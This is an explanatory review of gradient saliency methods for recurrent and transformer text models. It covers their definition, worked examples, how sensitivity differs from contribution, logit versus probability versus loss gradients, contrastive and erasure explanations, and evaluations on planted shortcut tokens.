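# Gradient saliency in sequence models: what it measures, where it misleads, and what it costs at every time step

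## What the gradient of an output with respect to an input measures

Gradient saliency scores each input of a neural network by the absolute value of a derivative, which measures how fast the output would change if that input moved slightly and all the others stayed fixed. This is an exact quantity, but it is narrower than the word "importance" suggests. Researchers use the scores to rank the words of a text or the variables of a time series. Much of the method's appeal is its speed. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) ranks gradient methods as the fastest because they reuse the derivative routines that deep learning libraries already have for training.

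### Sequence models and backpropagation

A sequence model takes ordered inputs and gives an output at the last step or at every step. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020), a review of ways to explain such models, describes the data as a list of steps, each with one or more values, called features. A stock price might be one number per day, and a patient's vital signs might be several numbers per hour. In text, the steps are words or pieces of words.

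A network computes with numbers, so its first layer replaces each word with an embedding, a vector that represents the word. Tixier (2017) explains in *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* that this works better than giving every word its own dimension because related words can have similar vectors, so what a model has learned about "president" carries over to "Obama".

The recurrent network is the simplest sequence model with a memory. It processes the input vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$ one at a time. At each step it computes a hidden state $h_t$ from the new input and the previous state, then computes the output $y_t$ from $h_t$. A classifier ends with one logit per class, a raw score that can be any real number. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

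Training requires the derivative of the model's error with respect to every weight (a number by which the network multiplies an input). Backpropagation computes these derivatives with the chain rule, starting from the output and multiplying local derivatives on the way back. A recurrent network contains a loop, which is usually handled by drawing one copy of the neurons for each time step, so that the loop becomes a chain, as Mehlig's textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) shows. The computation then runs through the steps in reverse chronological order, as *On the Variance of Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization* (2019) describes.

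Computing saliency requires two changes to the backpropagation used in training. The derivatives have to go back to the inputs, and, as Tixier points out, they start from the prediction rather than the error.

### The definition and where it came from

For output step $s$, input step $t$ and feature $i$, gradient saliency is

$$\left|\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_{t,i}}\right|.$$

Here $y_s$ must be a single number, so for a classifier we have to choose one class. In text, $i$ indexes the dimensions of the embedding, so each word has one score per dimension until we combine them. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady et al., 2020) defines the gradient score in the same way, per feature and per time step, but keeps its sign.

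Researchers used the derivative long before anyone called it saliency. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) cites papers from 1994 and 1995 that computed it for small networks under the name "sensitivity analysis", partly to find inputs that a network did not need. To judge a variable over a whole dataset, researchers summarised the derivatives over many samples. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) still recommends sensitivity analysis for removing redundant features.

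Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used the derivative to explain individual predictions. Their "explanation vector" for a two-class model is the gradient of the predicted probability at one data point. They argued that explaining a model over the whole dataset neglects local peculiarities, for instance because positive and negative effects cancel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the gradient to a large image classifier and drew its absolute values as a "saliency map" with one score per pixel.

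They also tested the maps indirectly, by using them to locate objects in a 2013 challenge. Combined with a colour segmentation step, the maps gave a top-5 error of 46.4%, although the network was trained without bounding boxes. The winner, which was trained with them, reached 29.9%. This is decent evidence that large gradients tend to fall on the object, but weaker evidence that they fall on whatever the network relied on, since a network can also use the background.

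The two papers did not differentiate the same thing. Baehrens and colleagues took the probability, Simonyan and colleagues the logit. The latter gave their reason while discussing a related technique, which generates an image that maximises a class: a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. The same problem affects saliency. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ its probability, then

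$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}\right),$$

and an input that leaves $S_c$ alone but lowers a rival's logit still gets a score. Neither choice is wrong. They answer different questions, and a saliency figure whose caption omits the choice is hard to interpret.

### The Taylor reading, worked by hand

Simonyan and colleagues start from a model that needs no explaining, a linear score $S = w^\top x + b$, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its input. A deep network is not linear. Close to one particular input $x$, however, the first-order Taylor expansion puts a linear function in its place:

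$$y_s(x + \delta) \approx y_s(x) + \sum_{t,i} \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_{t,i}}\,\delta_{t,i}.$$

The derivatives are the weights of this linear approximation. If only one input changes, by a small amount $\delta$, the output changes by about the derivative for that input times $\delta$. A saliency of 2 means that adding 0.01 to the input raises or lowers the output by about 0.02.

A recurrence with two features, $a$ and $b$, is small enough to do on paper:

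$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 2a_t + 0.1\,b_t, \qquad y_t = h_t, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

Each state keeps half of the previous one. Substituting the earlier states into the third gives

$$y_3 = 2a_3 + 0.1b_3 + a_2 + 0.05b_2 + 0.5a_1 + 0.025b_1,$$

and the saliencies for $y_3$ are the coefficients.

| Input step | Saliency of $a$ | Saliency of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 |

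Backpropagation produces the same table without the substitution. The derivative of $y_3$ is 1 with respect to $h_3$, 0.5 with respect to $h_2$, and 0.25 with respect to $h_1$. At each time step, backpropagation multiplies this derivative by 2 to get the derivative with respect to $a$ and by 0.1 to get the one with respect to $b$. The halving at each step back is a mild case of the vanishing gradients that affect early inputs in many recurrent networks.

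One backward pass produced all six numbers. In general, one pass gives the derivatives of one output number with respect to all inputs at all steps. For a text of 500 words with 300-dimensional embeddings, that is 150,000 derivatives. A perturbation method, which changes or removes an input and measures what happens to the output, would have to run the model again for each of the 500 words. On images this can be very slow; *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) mentions perturbation runs of up to hours for one image. Each output number needs its own backward pass, so explaining $y_1$ and $y_2$ as well would take two more.

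### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose that at step 3 the inputs are $a_3 = 1$ and $b_3 = 100$. Then $a_3$ adds 2 to the output and $b_3$ adds 10, yet the saliency of $a_3$ is twenty times that of $b_3$. This is because saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a small further change in an input, while the amounts 2 and 10 are contributions. An input's contribution is how much the output changes when the input goes from a reference value, here zero, to its present value.

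Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar is better invested in $x_2$, where it returns about ten times as much. But if the investor has already put \$100,000 into $x_1$ and \$1,000 into $x_2$, then \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 comes from $x_1$ and only \$10,000 from $x_2$. Using the gradients to explain where the capital came from would wrongly suggest that $x_2$ contributed more.

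Multiplying the derivative by the input's value gives an estimate of contribution:

$$x_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x_{t,i}}.$$

This is gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) identifies it as a first-order Taylor approximation of how the output would change if the input were zero. In the recurrence it gives exactly 2 and 10, because the recurrence is linear. On a curved function it can be far off, because it applies the slope at the present value all the way down to zero. For $y = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the gradient is 6 and the product is 18, but setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by only 9.

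Zero must also be a sensible point of comparison. It is for rainfall, but for a temperature in Celsius, "contribution relative to zero" means relative to the freezing point of water, which may be irrelevant to the question.

### Units

Let $b$ be a weight in grams. Someone now records it in kilograms and rewrites the model to match, so that every prediction stays the same. The value at step 3 drops from 100 to 0.1 and the coefficient climbs from 0.1 to 100. With $b$ in grams, $a$ had the larger saliency by a factor of twenty; with $b$ in kilograms, $b$ leads by a factor of fifty. Nothing about the model's behaviour has changed. (Gradient times input still gives 10, since the two conversions cancel.)

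Pizarroso and colleagues warn about this and advise normalising the inputs first. The common method is to standardise each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training data, as Baehrens and colleagues did in their experiments with flowers and chemical compounds. The derivative with respect to a standardised input equals the original derivative times the standard deviation, so the score becomes the change in output per typical variation of the input. If $a$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and $b$ has one of 50 grams, their saliencies at step 3 become 1 and 5, regardless of the unit used to measure $b$.

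Standardising makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it also makes the score depend on the dataset. The same model with the same input will give different saliencies if the training data had a wider spread. Standardising also moves the zero point. If $b$ averages 80 grams, a standardised value of zero means 80 grams, and gradient times input for $b_3 = 100$ falls from 10 to 2. The new value is the contribution relative to an average $b$, which is often more useful, but readers need to know which of the two a table reports.

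### What the absolute value discards

If the coefficient of $b$ were $-0.1$, every saliency in the table would stay the same, though $b$ would now lower the output. The missing sign may not matter for ranking what the output responds to, but a doctor needs it to know whether a reading raised or lowered a predicted risk. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison of methods because the absolute value hides whether an input is evidence for or against an output.

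The largest experiment in Baehrens and colleagues shows how informative the gradient's sign can be. It used a Gaussian process classifier (a statistical model, not a neural network) to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations, from counts of 142 molecular substructures. The researchers ranked the substructures by their average signed gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures already known to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. Five known to have the opposite, detoxifying effect had a mean rank of 138 out of 142. Ranking by absolute values would not have distinguished a strong toxic effect from a strong detoxifying one.

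### A score for one input and small changes

In the same experiment, epoxides, one of the harmful substructures, had positive gradients in almost all the non-steroid compounds that contained them. In steroids, their gradients were slightly negative, which agrees with an older finding that steroids are immune to the harmful effect of epoxides. A feature's gradient in a nonlinear model is therefore local to each compound, and an average over compounds may not describe any of them.

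A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to an input, so it can also miss the effect of larger ones. Baehrens and colleagues describe a dataset with three clusters in a row, where the middle cluster belongs to a different class from its neighbours. The gradient is zero at the centre of the middle cluster because the class probability peaks there, although a long enough move to the left or right would change the class. They propose using second derivatives, which identify the relevant axis but not which way to move on it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that a gradient can also vanish because the function has flattened out, even when the input had a large effect on the output before that point.

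Saliency does not measure the effect of removing an input, because removal is a large change and the gradient describes only small ones. This is a particular problem for text, where the natural question is what the model would have predicted without a given word. The derivative describes the effect of slightly shifting the word's embedding, and the shifted vector usually does not correspond to any word.

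Sources differ on how far the slope itself can be trusted. Adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes no prediction by more than 0.001, but it can change the slope by as much as 1, ten times the entire gradient of $b_3$ in the recurrence. Pizarroso and colleagues' claim that all sufficiently accurate networks have the same derivatives, whatever their structure or training, therefore seems too strong. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* is more cautious, stating that the gradients of highly nonlinear networks fluctuate widely and can change abruptly.

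Saliencies for individual inputs cannot capture interactions between them. In $y = ab$ with both inputs at zero, both saliencies are zero, yet raising $a$ and $b$ together to 1 raises the output to 1. No single number for $a$ could express this, because the effect of $a$ depends on $b$. Ancona and colleagues prove a version of this for gradient times input and four related methods. They show that a model must behave linearly for the scores in every possible group of features to add up to the effect of removing that group.

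## Word saliency in a sentiment classifier

In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the second clause is praise on its own, but after the first it only softens a complaint. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, ran three small recurrent classifiers on this and two simpler sentences, and plotted the gradient saliency of every word. For one classifier, nearly all the saliency fell on the clause whose sentiment was the opposite of the classifier's prediction.

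### The data and the three models

The classifiers were trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Every sentence, and every phrase and word inside it, has a sentiment label, for a total of 215,154 labelled phrases. There are five classes of label, from very negative to very positive, and a coarser version of the task uses only positive and negative.

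The simplest of the three models is a recurrent network that updates its hidden state by

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + V e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of word $t$, and $W$ and $V$ are tables of weights. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so it is steep near zero and almost flat for large inputs. The second model is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which adds gates: numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the new word enters the memory and how much of the old memory stays. The third is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence once in each direction and joins the two final states. The embeddings and hidden states had 60 dimensions. Accuracy on whole sentences rose with the complexity of the model.

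| Model | Five classes | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| LSTM | 46.9% | 87.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 48.8% | 87.8% |

Guessing at random among five classes would give 20% accuracy, so all three models had learned a good deal, but even the best misclassified about half the sentences.

### Three sentences with "hate"

Li and colleagues use the same Taylor approximation as Simonyan and colleagues. They define the saliency of an embedding dimension as the absolute derivative of the correct class's score with respect to that dimension. One backward pass gives 60 values per word, and they plot all of them, with a row for each word and a column for each dimension. They describe these values both as the sensitivity of the decision and as each dimension's contribution to it. The choice between these two readings hardly matters for the first two example sentences.

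In "I hate the movie", all three models had high saliency on "hate". The LSTM's heatmap was more concentrated there than the simple network's, and the bidirectional LSTM had almost no saliency on the other words. All three models correctly classified the longer sentence "I hate the movie that I saw last night", and "hate" still stood out, but the simple network also had a lot of saliency on words unrelated to sentiment.

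Li and colleagues suggest that the focus is sharper because gates help an LSTM filter out irrelevant words. That is plausible, but the bidirectional model has another advantage. Its backward half reads "hate" second to last, so very little processing separates that word from the output. Three sentences are too few to distinguish between these explanations, especially since Li and colleagues built all three around an obvious sentiment word.

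Three models produced different saliency heatmaps for the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The LSTM's saliency was mostly on the first clause, the bidirectional LSTM's was on both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting", and the simple network's was almost entirely on the second clause.

The first clause decided the classification despite its low saliency in that last heatmap. The simple network classified the full sentence as very negative, but when Li and colleagues gave it only "though the plot is interesting", it confidently classified that clause as positive. The network had therefore kept information from the first clause, even though the heatmap resembles a case of vanishing gradients, in which information from early inputs is lost. Li and colleagues concede that first derivatives do not capture everything they wanted to see, perhaps because derivatives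 only roughly approximate individual contributions and may not suffice for highly nonlinear models.

A model with two inputs can reproduce the whole pattern. Let $x_1$ stand for the first clause and $x_2$ for the second, and let a positive $y$ mean a positive review:

$$y = 2\tanh(3x_1) + x_2.$$

With $x_1 = -1$ (hatred) and $x_2 = 1$ (interest), $y$ is about $-0.99$, a negative review. The saliency of $x_1$ is only 0.06, because tanh is nearly flat at −3, while the saliency of $x_2$ is 1. Removing the first clause sets $x_1$ to zero and changes $y$ to 1, a positive review, so $x_1$ determines the sign of the output even though its saliency is about one-seventeenth that of $x_2$.

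Li and colleagues did not test whether their network's tanh units had flattened out in this way, so this is only a possible explanation. But it shows that a heatmap can mislead even when the derivative is correct, because readers can mistake sensitivity for contribution.

### The class score and the loss

There is a further complication. Li and colleagues define saliency by the class score, without specifying whether this is a logit or a probability, but they describe their sentiment heatmaps as derivatives of the loss. The loss is the error that training reduces. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, $\ell = -\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class $c$. Written with the logits $S_j$, this is

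$$\ell = -S_c + \log \sum_j e^{S_j}.$$

Differentiating with respect to an input $x$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = -\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} + \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}.$$

The sum includes the correct class. If we take that term out and collect the rest, we get

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = -(1-p_c)\left[\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_{j \neq c} \alpha_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}\right], \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_c}.$$

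The bracket compares the correct class with an average of the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. The factor in front is the total probability of the wrong classes, so it shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct class. If $p_c$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 while the bracket stays the same, every loss saliency in the sentence falls to a tenth of its value.

This factor is the same for every word in a sentence, so it cannot explain why the simple network had so little saliency on its first clause, but it matters when we compare sentences or models. If we draw heatmaps for three models on one colour scale, the most confident model will have the palest map, even if all three respond to the words in the same proportions. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) adds that when the loss gradient is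 close to zero, noise left over from training can easily dominate it.

Rearranging the probability gradient from the previous section in the same way gives the same bracket, multiplied by $p_c(1-p_c)$. The loss and probability gradients for the same class therefore rank the words of any one sentence identically. They differ most in size when the model is confidently wrong, because the probability of the correct class and its gradient are then both close to zero, while the factor in the loss gradient is close to 1.

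The logit $S_c$ has no such factor, so its gradient does not shrink just because the model is confident. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities but accept this as a reason to use logits with methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. However, a logit's gradient leaves out the other classes, so it can rank the words differently from the probability's gradient. The heatmaps in the 2015 paper may differ from those its definition would have produced.

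### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret have a more basic objection to logit gradients. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to every logit of a classifier. The softmax then gives

$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_j e^{S_j + g}} = \frac{e^g\, e^{S_c}}{e^g \sum_j e^{S_j}} = p_c.$$

The probabilities and predictions stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, which we can choose freely. Two classifiers that always give the same probabilities can therefore have completely different logit saliency maps.

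Suppose a two-class model represents "hate" and "movie" by one number each. The derivative with respect to "hate" is 2 for the negative logit and −1 for the positive logit, and neither logit depends on "movie". The model gives the negative class a probability of 0.9. We then add three times the "movie" input to both logits and compare the saliencies where that input is zero.

| Output number | "hate" before | "movie" before | "hate" after | "movie" after |
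|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative logit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Probability of negative | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Loss, if negative is correct | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Negative logit minus positive logit | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

After the change, the logit ranks "movie" above "hate", though "movie" still has no influence on the classification. The other three rows stay the same. The difference between two logits is unaffected because $g$ cancels:

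$$\nabla\big[(S_a + g) - (S_b + g)\big] = \nabla(S_a - S_b).$$

The gradient of the difference also lacks the factor that makes the loss gradient shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. Because the difference is a single number, computing its gradient takes only one backward pass.

The argument proves that such shifts are possible, but not that ordinary training produces large ones. One reason to expect small shifts in a two-class model is that each training example changes the final-layer weights of the two logits by equal and opposite amounts, since raising one probability lowers the other. Any part the weights share therefore comes from their random starting values, not from training. If those values are small, each logit is close to the negative of the other, and its gradient is about half the gradient of their difference, up to sign.

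With more classes, the choice can make a visible difference. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed explaining image classifiers by the weighted comparison in the brackets above, and showed that this amounts to differentiating the probability. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiment on nine networks. They changed each pixel by up to 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of the gradient's sign. Following the gradient of the logit raised the logit. Following the weighted comparison, or the gradient of the difference between the target logit and the largest other logit, raised the probability and the accuracy. The logit of one class is therefore a poor choice for explaining what would change the decision.

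Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why logit gradients look sensible when they could be arbitrary. They suggest that a logit partly reflects how typical an input is of its class, and that the logit's gradient picks up this information about the data. To test the idea, they trained versions of an image classifier whose logits followed the distribution of the data to different degrees. They then removed the pixels that each version's gradients ranked as least important and measured how well an ordinary classifier still performed. The ordinary classifier's own gradients were worse at finding pixels it could do without than gradients from the versions that followed the data more closely. This result casts doubt on using a logit gradient to learn what a particular model relies on, and Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid such gradients where they can.

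Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that people can also deliberately make gradient-based interpretations of text models misleading without affecting the models' predictions.

### Why one word and not another

We can use a logit difference to ask why the model favoured one output over another, which is a narrower question than we can ask with a single logit. This is especially useful for a language model, which chooses the next token (a word or piece of a word) from tens of thousands. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, call the chosen token the target and the alternative the foil. They subtract the foil's output from the target's, take the gradient of the difference, and add up its absolute values over the embedding dimensions. They also have a contrastive version of gradient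 times input.

Their example is "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". This is reasonable, since "from" needs a verb ending in "-ing", but it does not explain why the verb was "barking". The word that favours "barking" is "dog" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" when the foil is "walking". Ordinary gradient times input mixes the effects of grammar and meaning, and a foil that fits the grammar equally well removes the effect of grammar.

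To test this more broadly, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the plural "teenagers" rules out "herself". They wrote rules to find the deciding word in twelve sets of such pairs, then checked how highly each method ranked it for two language models. Contrastive scores generally ranked it higher than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. The test assumes that the models use the same evidence as a grammarian, so it measures agreement with linguistic expectations and tests faithfulness only indirectly.

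Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, which gave 4,000 answers.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

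Erasure here means setting a word's embedding to zero and measuring how the output changes. For both methods, the contrastive version improved accuracy by about one and a half percentage points, a small gain that Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant. The students found contrastive erasure useful much more often than ordinary erasure, but their accuracy barely changed, which is a good reason not to judge an explanation by how helpful it feels.

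For sentiment, contrastive explanations may add very little to ordinary ones. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared the two on a two-class version of the Stanford data. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a relative of gradient times input with special rules for passing scores back through the network. The words selected by the two kinds of explanation had an agreement score of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with two classes, an ordinary explanation already contrasts one class with the other. The mirror-image logits described above would have the same effect.

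They then tried a task with five medical occupations, where contrast could matter more. Human annotators marked about half as many words when asked, for example, why someone was a nurse rather than a physician. But across all occupations, the contrastive and ordinary model explanations matched the human choices about equally well. The case for contrastive explanations is therefore much stronger for language models, which choose among thousands of possible next words, than for small classifiers.

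### Erasing words

Choosing a better output number does not solve the problem of the "though" sentence. Even if $y$ in the two-input model above is a logit difference, the first clause still has a saliency of 0.06. Running the network on the second clause alone exposed the problem in 2015, which amounts to erasing the first clause and looking at the prediction.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, turned this check into a general method. Two of them had worked on the 2015 paper, and they now criticised it for relying on the "overly strong assumption" that the decision score is a linear combination of the input features. The criticism is a little too strong if applied to the derivative itself, but it is fair of the earlier paper, which also interpreted saliency as contribution.

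Their alternative is to erase a word, run the model again and compare the loss on the correct label. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means erasure hurts, as in their tables, the importance of a word $w$ is

$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \frac{\ell(e \text{ without } w) - \ell(e)}{\ell(e)},$$

where $E$ is the set of test examples that contain $w$. They applied it to new versions of the same three kinds of model, with five-class accuracies of 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6%. The word "masterpiece" scored 3.3 in the simple network, 32 in the LSTM and 104 in the bidirectional LSTM. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky conclude that the LSTMs are more sensitive to sentiment words, and again suggest the gates as the reason.

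Some of that gap may arise because the formula divides by the original loss, which is tiny when the model is confident. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.5, the score is 5.6, but a drop from 0.99 to 0.5 gives a score of 68. Confidence makes loss gradients smaller and these erasure scores larger, so comparing models by either measure is unsafe without also checking their probabilities.

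An erasure score has a sign, unlike an absolute gradient. A negative score means the model does better without the word, so negative scores help find the causes of errors. The most harmful word for the bidirectional LSTM was "revelatory", with a score of −0.90, in a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance". Another harmful word was "bonehead", in praise for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Both are sentiment words whose usual meaning did not determine the sentiment of the sentence.

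Erasing one word at a time can also miss important words. If a review calls a film both "terrible" and "awful", deleting either word may not change the prediction because the other is enough. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky therefore also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted class. A review of 120 words has $2^{120}$ subsets, too many to try, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to choose which words to erase. It earned a reward only if the prediction changed, and a larger one for erasing fewer words.

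They tested this on hotel reviews with separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location. In the examples they print, the erased words often concern the relevant aspect, such as complaints about the rooms, but sometimes they concern another aspect or the hotel in general. Because the search is approximate, we cannot tell whether the classifier relied on these unrelated words or the second model chose poorly.

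Like any perturbation method, erasure needs another run of the model for every word it scores. The shortened texts are also often unlike anything people write. When the model's output for "I the movie" differs from its output for "I hate the movie", some of the difference may come from the broken grammar.

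## One score per word, tested on data with known answers

Li and colleagues plotted every dimension of every embedding in their heatmaps, so readers had to judge by eye which word had the darkest row. Koupaee and Wang (2018) drew the same kind of map for another type of network in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*. To rank words, we need a single score for each, but the several ways of combining the dimensions can put the same words in opposite orders.

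### Four reductions and two words

Let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to one word's embedding $e$, which has $d$ dimensions. The usual reductions are

$$L_1 = \sum_k |g_k|, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k g_k, \qquad g \cdot e = \sum_k g_k e_k.$$

The last is gradient times input, added up over the dimensions. Two words with two-dimensional embeddings are enough to make the reductions disagree.

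| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.3, −0.4) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Embedding | (1, 0.5) | (2, 3) |
| L1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| L2 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Mean | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A ranks first under either norm, and B ranks first under the other two scores. The output is more sensitive to A's embedding, but A's two products, 0.3 and −0.2, mostly cancel. B has a smaller gradient, but its embedding is long and points in nearly the same direction as the gradient.

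The names of these reductions are not standard. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses "mean" for the average of the absolute values, which ranks words the same way as L1. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) leaves the square root out of its L2 norm, which does not change the ranking within a text but can change an average over many texts. *GlobEnc* (2022) multiplies gradient and embedding dimension by dimension, then takes the L2 norm of the products instead of summing them, which gives A and B the same score of 0.36.

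### What the norms measure

If we move the embedding by a small vector $\delta$, the output changes by about $g \cdot \delta$. Suppose $\delta$ has length 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between it and the gradient. Then

$$g \cdot \delta = \|g\|_2 \cos\theta \le \|g\|_2,$$

and the two sides are equal when $\delta$ points along the gradient. The L2 norm is therefore the largest first-order change that a step of unit length can produce. For A, the best step is (0.6, −0.8), which gives 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5.

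The L1 norm is the largest first-order change possible when each dimension can move independently by up to one unit. Each term $g_k\delta_k$ is at most $|g_k|$, and it reaches that value when $\delta_k$ is 1 or −1, with the same sign as $g_k$, so the largest total is $\sum_k |g_k|$. For A, the step (1, −1) gives 0.7.

The signed mean, multiplied by $d$, is the first-order change when every dimension rises by one unit, and we rarely have a reason to care about that direction. If we rotated all the embeddings and adjusted the model's first layer to match, every prediction would stay the same. L2 and gradient times input would also stay the same, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles. But a rotation that turns A's gradient into (0.5, 0) lowers its L1 norm from 0.7 to 0.5 and changes its mean from −0.05 to 0.25.

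Most of the steps in these definitions do not end at the embedding of a real word. For a real replacement with embedding $e'$, the first-order estimate of the change in output is $g \cdot (e' - e)$. Suppose A's closest alternative has the embedding (1.4, 0.8), at a distance of 0.5. The estimated change is $0.3 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0$, although another step of the same length could change the output by 0.25. A word can therefore have a high L2 score even if no plausible substitute would affect the prediction.

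### Words planted to decide the label

These definitions do not show which reduction best finds the words a model relies on. In one film review sentence, the L2 norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score and gradient times input gave it the lowest, for the same model and prediction. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) use this example to motivate a test in which they controlled which words the model relied on.

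Bastings and colleagues added special tokens to the vocabulary that did not occur in the original data. In the simplest version, they copied a real text, inserted one of two tokens at a random position and set the label according to which token they had inserted. A classifier can then learn a shortcut, a rule that gives the right label without any understanding of the text. Real classifiers learn such rules too. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which sentiment models largely ignored the rest of a review if it contained a rating like "3 out of 10".

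A rating consists of several words in a particular order, so they also built two harder shortcuts. In one, a special token determined the label only if another was present. In the other, the order of two tokens determined the label. They scattered single special tokens through ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone was not enough to predict the label. The additions made each dataset 20% larger.

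Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. Models trained on the mixed data correctly classified at least 99.7% of test texts containing a shortcut. Models trained only on the original data got 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. These checks make the test much stronger than checking whether saliency falls on words that look important to a person.

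The experiment covered short film review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The models were a bidirectional LSTM and BERT, a transformer. A transformer processes all positions in parallel and uses weights called attention to mix information between them. Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of planted tokens among the one or two highest-scoring tokens. The figures below average their results over the three datasets.

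| Model | Reduction | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | L2 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | Signed mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| BERT | L2 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT | Signed mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

A random ranking scored 0.10 or less. The L1 and L2 norms gave almost the same results, but whether a norm or gradient times input worked better depended on the model. For the LSTM on toxic comments with one planted token, precision rose from 0.37 with L2 to 1.00 with gradient times input. For BERT on short reviews, the same switch lowered precision from 0.99 to 0.29. Both methods use the same derivatives, so in each case the derivatives contained the information, and the wrong way of reducing them to one score per word lost it.

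Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. They did not test this, and it would not explain why gradient times input did so badly on BERT. That may be partly because gradient times input can give a decisive token a negative score, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. A norm is never negative. With the token-in-context shortcut in full reviews, a reader of the LSTM's gradient-times-input ranking had to go through 212 tokens on average to find both planted ones, compared with 161 for a random ranking.

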